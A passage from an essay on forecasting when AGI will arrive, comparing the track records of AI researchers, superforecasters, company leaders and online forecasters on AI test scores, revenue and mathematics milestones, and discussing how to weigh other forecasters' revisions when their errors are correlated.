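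A forecaster can still use the failed predictions to judge how much weight to give a new one. If experts say AGI is near in every decade, they will say so in this one whether or not it is near, and she learns nothing from it. If they have said so only occasionally, a new prediction is real evidence.

Suppose that experts always raise an alarm in the decade before AGI, and that the forecaster starts with an 18.5% chance of AGI within ten years. She looks at the six decades from 1956 to 2016. (She leaves out the latest one, because AGI might still arrive within ten years of its alarms.)

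| Decades with a false alarm | Likelihood ratio of a new alarm | AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 18.5% |
| 3 of 6 | 2 | 31% |
| 2 of 6 | 3 | 41% |

The right row depends on whose alarms she counts. Enthusiastic futurists fit close to the first row. Muehlhauser's history suggests that leading AI researchers belong nearer the last, because after about 1973 few of them saw human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Six decades is too short a record to estimate the ratio precisely, and she can't be sure that the people raising alarms now resemble those of the 1960s.

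If researchers are alarmed by test results and trends that she has already used in her forecast, updating on their alarm would mostly count the same evidence twice. She should apply the full ratio only if they know something she doesn't.

### What forecasters have to go on in 2026

Simon, Minsky and Rosenblatt had a few programs that each worked on a small, tidy problem, and no measure of how fast such programs were improving. They also had almost no computing power. In 1961, Minsky thought it unlikely but possible that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704. Shannon noted that the neural networks of the time had at most a few thousand simulated cells, compared with billions in the brain.

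By the 1990s, Vinge and Moravec could measure the growth of computing power, but they had no general system to show that more of it would produce intelligence. Forecasters in 2026 can try general systems that prove theorems and finish software projects that would take a person months, and they have several years of measurements of how such abilities have grown. METR has also estimated how much AI is speeding up its own development. The forecasters who failed in the 1960s extrapolated from a few demonstrations, so their failures count much less against forecasts based on these systems and measurements.

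People can still commit the "first-step fallacy", which a 1982 Fortune article quoted by Muehlhauser warned against. They see a simple program work and assume that a practical, intelligent machine will follow. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that when he arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974, progress was so fast that general intelligence seemed close. A few years later, researchers found that the methods behind the simple demonstrations weren't working on larger and more complicated problems.

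Today's methods have passed this test in programming, where they went from tasks of a few minutes to projects of several months, but not yet in work without clear goals or easy checks, such as deciding which research is worth doing. Someone who forecasts AGI from the programming results alone is making the same inference as Hillis's colleagues did in 1974, though from much stronger results.

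## Which forecasters have anticipated new systems best?

Most predictions from the 1950s to the 1990s came from individuals who each chose their own milestone. Since 2016, researchers have asked large groups of people the same precise questions, and enough of the outcomes are now known to compare the groups' accuracy. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival date before AGI arrives, so the comparison uses forecasts of AI's test results, revenue and effects on the economy. Nearly every group underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, and the people who follow AI most closely were the most accurate.

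### AI researchers

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run four surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. The latest, from December 2024, had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The first three gave these medians for HLMI, when machines outdo people at every task, and for the automation of all occupations:

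| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | All occupations automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved in six years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that it then came 13 years closer in the 14 months between the second and third surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the change may also reflect who answered, since AI Impacts drew its respondents from six publication venues in 2023 and only two in 2022.

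The surveys also covered 32 smaller milestones. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the first two surveys on these soon after ChatGPT's release, and the 2016 respondents did very well. Six milestones had come earlier than their median forecast and six later, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

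The 2022 respondents answered the same questions and did far worse. Nine milestones came earlier than their median forecast and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five milestones that respondents had put four to ten years away. They also predicted 2027 for a poker milestone that a program had reached in 2019.

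Alexander suspects that respondents choose a wait based on how hard a task sounds, such as five to ten years for one that sounds moderately hard, whatever year it is. That wait happened to be about right in 2016, but in 2022 the tasks that sounded moderately hard were months away or already done. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, compared with six years for someone who always gives the same wait and none for someone with a settled view and no new information.

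Respondents moved their dates for advanced mathematics much earlier, but not early enough. The median date for AI proving theorems fit for a top journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey, but OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054, some 30 years away. AI solved one of the seven in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and in November a proof found with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis.

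A large sample doesn't correct an error that most of its members share, and it doesn't help if they have no firm opinion to report. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave HLMI a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s, but 80,000 Hours notes that they gave only a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. HLMI includes that job, so it can't be more likely to arrive by about the same date. The 2016 respondents also contradicted themselves about sorting images. When asked for the year by which AI had a 50% chance of doing it, they answered 2020, but when asked for the chance by 2026, they also answered 50%.

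AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks with the answers about occupations. That would put the 2023 survey's headline date between 2047 and 2116. The combined date would summarise the responses more fairly, but it would be later than 2047, and events have pointed towards earlier dates.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

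In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked in teams, argued over their forecasts and could win prizes for good explanations. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI tests, and these are the chances that each group had given to what actually happened:

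| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the MATH competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on the MMLU exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups predicted slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer every time. Each of the four results alone favours the experts by between two to one and four to one. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results are independent, and all four came from the same surge in language models. The combined ratio is probably much nearer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

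Across all 38 questions in the tournament, though, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the true figure was $7.50. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists were more optimistic about their own field than the superforecasters were. The AI experts may have known more about AI, or they may have had the usual enthusiasm for their own field and been lucky that AI progress justified it.

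Individual members of both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which makes such rules hard to beat. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

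Superforecasters had already underestimated progress on AI tests in a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised in mid-2021. They predicted scores for June 2022. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, and the best models got 50% and 68%. Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress on MATH. In mid-2022 he published new forecasts for the following summer, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, close to the middle of both. He had corrected his sense of the pace after one bad miss, but superforecasters still underestimated it in the tournament in late 2022.

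The worst forecast may have been for the cost of the most expensive training run of 2030, which both groups put at between $100 million and $180 million. The experts had started with a much higher figure and moved away from the truth by lowering it after talking to other forecasters.

The tournament also asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve job-interview programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median forecasts as 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Superforecasters who answered a later survey gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully. That milestone is harder, so the two forecasts are consistent. But 38% of superforecasters agreed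 that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only 26% had given it even odds by 2070, nearly the same deadline.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its followers to predict the year's results. The 421 people who answered were mostly early in their careers and unusually worried about AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They were also good at the task, as Epoch AI found:

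| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

(Some people answered before OpenAI's o3 model raised three of the starting scores, when FrontierMath's record was only 2%.)

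The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of AI scientists, company staff, economists and superforecasters is more distinguished, but it expected slower progress. Its median expert predicted AI scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one season's problems, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

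The same thing happened with METR's time horizon. In a spring 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters expected AI to reach 80% reliability on tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He had expected faster progress than most of the panel, forecasting a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents, who made their forecasts months before Todd, had expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than he expected by the end of 2026.

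Todd traces his error to two habits. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of test scores in percentage points, even though at the low end of a test a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved once he corrected both. He did better on METR's measure, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seems on track.

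Most people also underestimated revenue, which is harder to dismiss as an artefact of tests. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

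Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The correct forecasts about GDP are weak evidence of who understands AI best. People with short and long timelines both made them, so the likelihood ratio between the two camps is close to 1. But the accuracy of these forecasts does count against anyone who claimed that abilities like those of 2026 would already have transformed the economy.

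### Company leaders

Todd found that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too early, and only slightly so. A reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to conflict with this. By September it had settled five famous predictions and marked four as misses. Three of the four came from company leaders: Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Musk on AI smarter than any human, and Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025.

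The two results differ mainly because late predictions are scored differently. A prediction that comes true four months after its deadline is a complete miss if predictions are scored as hits or misses, but a small error if they are scored by how many months off they were. Scoring by months is better for a forecaster who wants a date. The Ledger also selects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme.

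Leaders may have done well because they nearly always predict fast progress and progress has been fast, in which case their record would worsen if progress slowed. They do, however, see new systems months before outsiders. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few public figures to foresee the breakthroughs in mathematics. Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were more cautious than Schmidt. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd gave AI a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

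Applied to AGI, Todd's rule would extend Hassabis's forecast of two to three years to between two and nine. But the rule comes from 18 months of claims about coding, mathematics and revenue, and nobody has tested it on claims about events several years ahead. 80,000 Hours read leaders' statements from January 2025 as implying roughly a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. If 2026 ends without AGI, that result will carry only 0.4 bits of surprise, because the statements implied roughly a 75% chance of it.

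### From test scores to AGI dates

Forecasters who predict AI test scores well may still predict the arrival of AGI poorly. When AGI arrives depends on how fast AI masters the tests and on how much remains to be done afterwards, and so far forecasters have been judged almost entirely on their predictions about the tests.

Suppose that in 2025 Ana expects AI to master the main tests in 2030 and AGI to follow five years later, in 2035. Ben expects AI to master the tests in 2027 but thinks AGI will take another 25 years, until 2052. AI then masters the tests in 2027. Ben was right about the tests and Ana was wrong, but we still don't know who is right about the gap between the tests and AGI. If Ana keeps her gap of five years, her AGI date should move to 2032, even further from Ben's.

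Epoch AI contrasts the views of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with those of Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects AGI to take decades. Erdil's long timeline comes largely from doubt that test scores measure progress towards AGI, not from expecting lower scores. Among the AI Digest's respondents, those who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

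In spring 2026, the panel's experts gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by 2030, and its superforecasters said 2028. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, their median dates for it were 2050 and 2047, with AGI meaning an affordable system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work. Both groups put AGI very roughly 20 years after the software milestone. If AI reaches that milestone in 2027 and the experts keep the same gap, their AGI date moves only from 2050 to 2047. Underestimating progress on tests therefore doesn't by itself show that a mid-century date for AGI is wrong.

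This helps explain how experts can learn of fast progress and still give distant dates. Teams in the 2022 tournament listed faster-than-predicted progress among their reasons for expecting AGI sooner, but the superforecasters' median was still 2060. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, members of the newer panel raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. The superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs about twice as much as the experts did, but most people in both groups changed their estimates only a little.

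Experts who keep their AGI date after a surprising score may be right. They may conclude that the test was easier than it looked, as Barnett did with MATH. But if an expert's date doesn't change each time AI masters a test early, her forecast must be leaving more and more time between those tests and AGI. She should be able to say what AI still lacks and why she now expects that to take longer to supply.

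The best evidence that the forecast gaps are too long comes from mathematics. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. The gap turned out to be short, as AI's score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in the first nine months of 2026 and AI was settling famous open problems in the same year. Anyone who relied on a similar gap for AGI should shorten it somewhat, though less for work that can't be checked the way a proof can. METR found in November that models still designed poor tests of AI, so other gaps may not close as quickly.

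The tournament's first question about AGI itself will be settled in 2030. It asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI specialists 9%, though only five specialists answered. The result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't.

AI programs now make forecasts too, and their record raises the same doubt. In a Metaculus contest in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best programs, but by far too little to rule out luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the programs equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that researchers now need to find out how this skill declines on less ordinary ones. The date of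 AGI is among the least ordinary questions a forecaster can face, so the programs' skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to it.

### When to adopt someone else's revision

Most commentators can't test new systems thoroughly or build their own models, so they have to rely partly on other people. The tournament suggests this is sensible, since the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. But a median works by cancelling out individual errors, so it can't correct an error that everyone shares.

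Statisticians have a formula for the damage. If *n* forecasters are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters are worth | 100 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

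If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, expanding a panel from ten people to 100 barely improves the accuracy of its average forecast, and no panel of any size is more accurate than the average of two equally skilled forecasters whose errors are independent.

AGI forecasters are far from independent. The tournament teams argued for earlier dates on the grounds that other forecasts had recently moved earlier and that people who had thought longest about the subject expected AGI sooner. They cited Cotra and Karnofsky. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the nine AI specialists grew by 35%. The superforecasters could have converged because of good arguments or because of deference. A reader of Planned Obsolescence who had talked with several superforecasters thought that they deferred to one another a lot.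 He added that forecasters naturally learn this habit in tournaments, where the others are usually good. Deference is less safe on questions where none of them has a track record.

Surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues describe these methods as independent and count their agreement as a stronger signal. The methods differ, but the people who use them watched the same language models improve, and many read each other's work. Their forecasts have also moved later together. Over the year to February 2026, the Metaculus dates for the stricter AGI question moved two years later, and in 2025 the AI Futures Project and Greenblatt also pushed their dates back. Some of this agreement comes from shared evidence, which is a good reason to agree, but that evidence should count only once.

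Suppose a commentator gives AGI within ten years an 18.5% chance. She reads METR's report on Anthropic, assigns it a likelihood ratio of 2, and raises her estimate to 31%. Over the next week, three bloggers she respects announce that they have moved their dates because of the report. If she treats each announcement as new evidence with a ratio of 2, she ends up at 78%, although she has learned almost nothing since reading the report.

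She does learn a little. If three careful people moved much further than she did, she may have missed something in the report, and she should reread it or look at their arguments. Beyond that, how much of a revision to adopt depends on what caused it:

| Why the other forecaster moved | What the commentator should do |
|---|---|
| He saw data that outsiders can't see | Adopt much of the change, if he is reliable |
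| He read a public report that she hasn't read | Read it and make her own change |
| He read a report that she has already used | Change little or nothing |
| He corrected a mistake of his own | Check whether she made the same mistake |
| Other people had moved | Look for whatever moved them |

METR's staff, who saw Anthropic's internal data, belong in the first row. Much of Barnett's 2022 revision and part of Cotra's belong in the fourth row.

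Forecasters often revise their dates publicly without explaining why, which leaves a commentator to guess at the reasons. She can still check whether the forecaster has a scored track record on similar questions, and whether the new date refers to the same milestone as the old one. If neither is clear, she loses little by waiting for an explanation.
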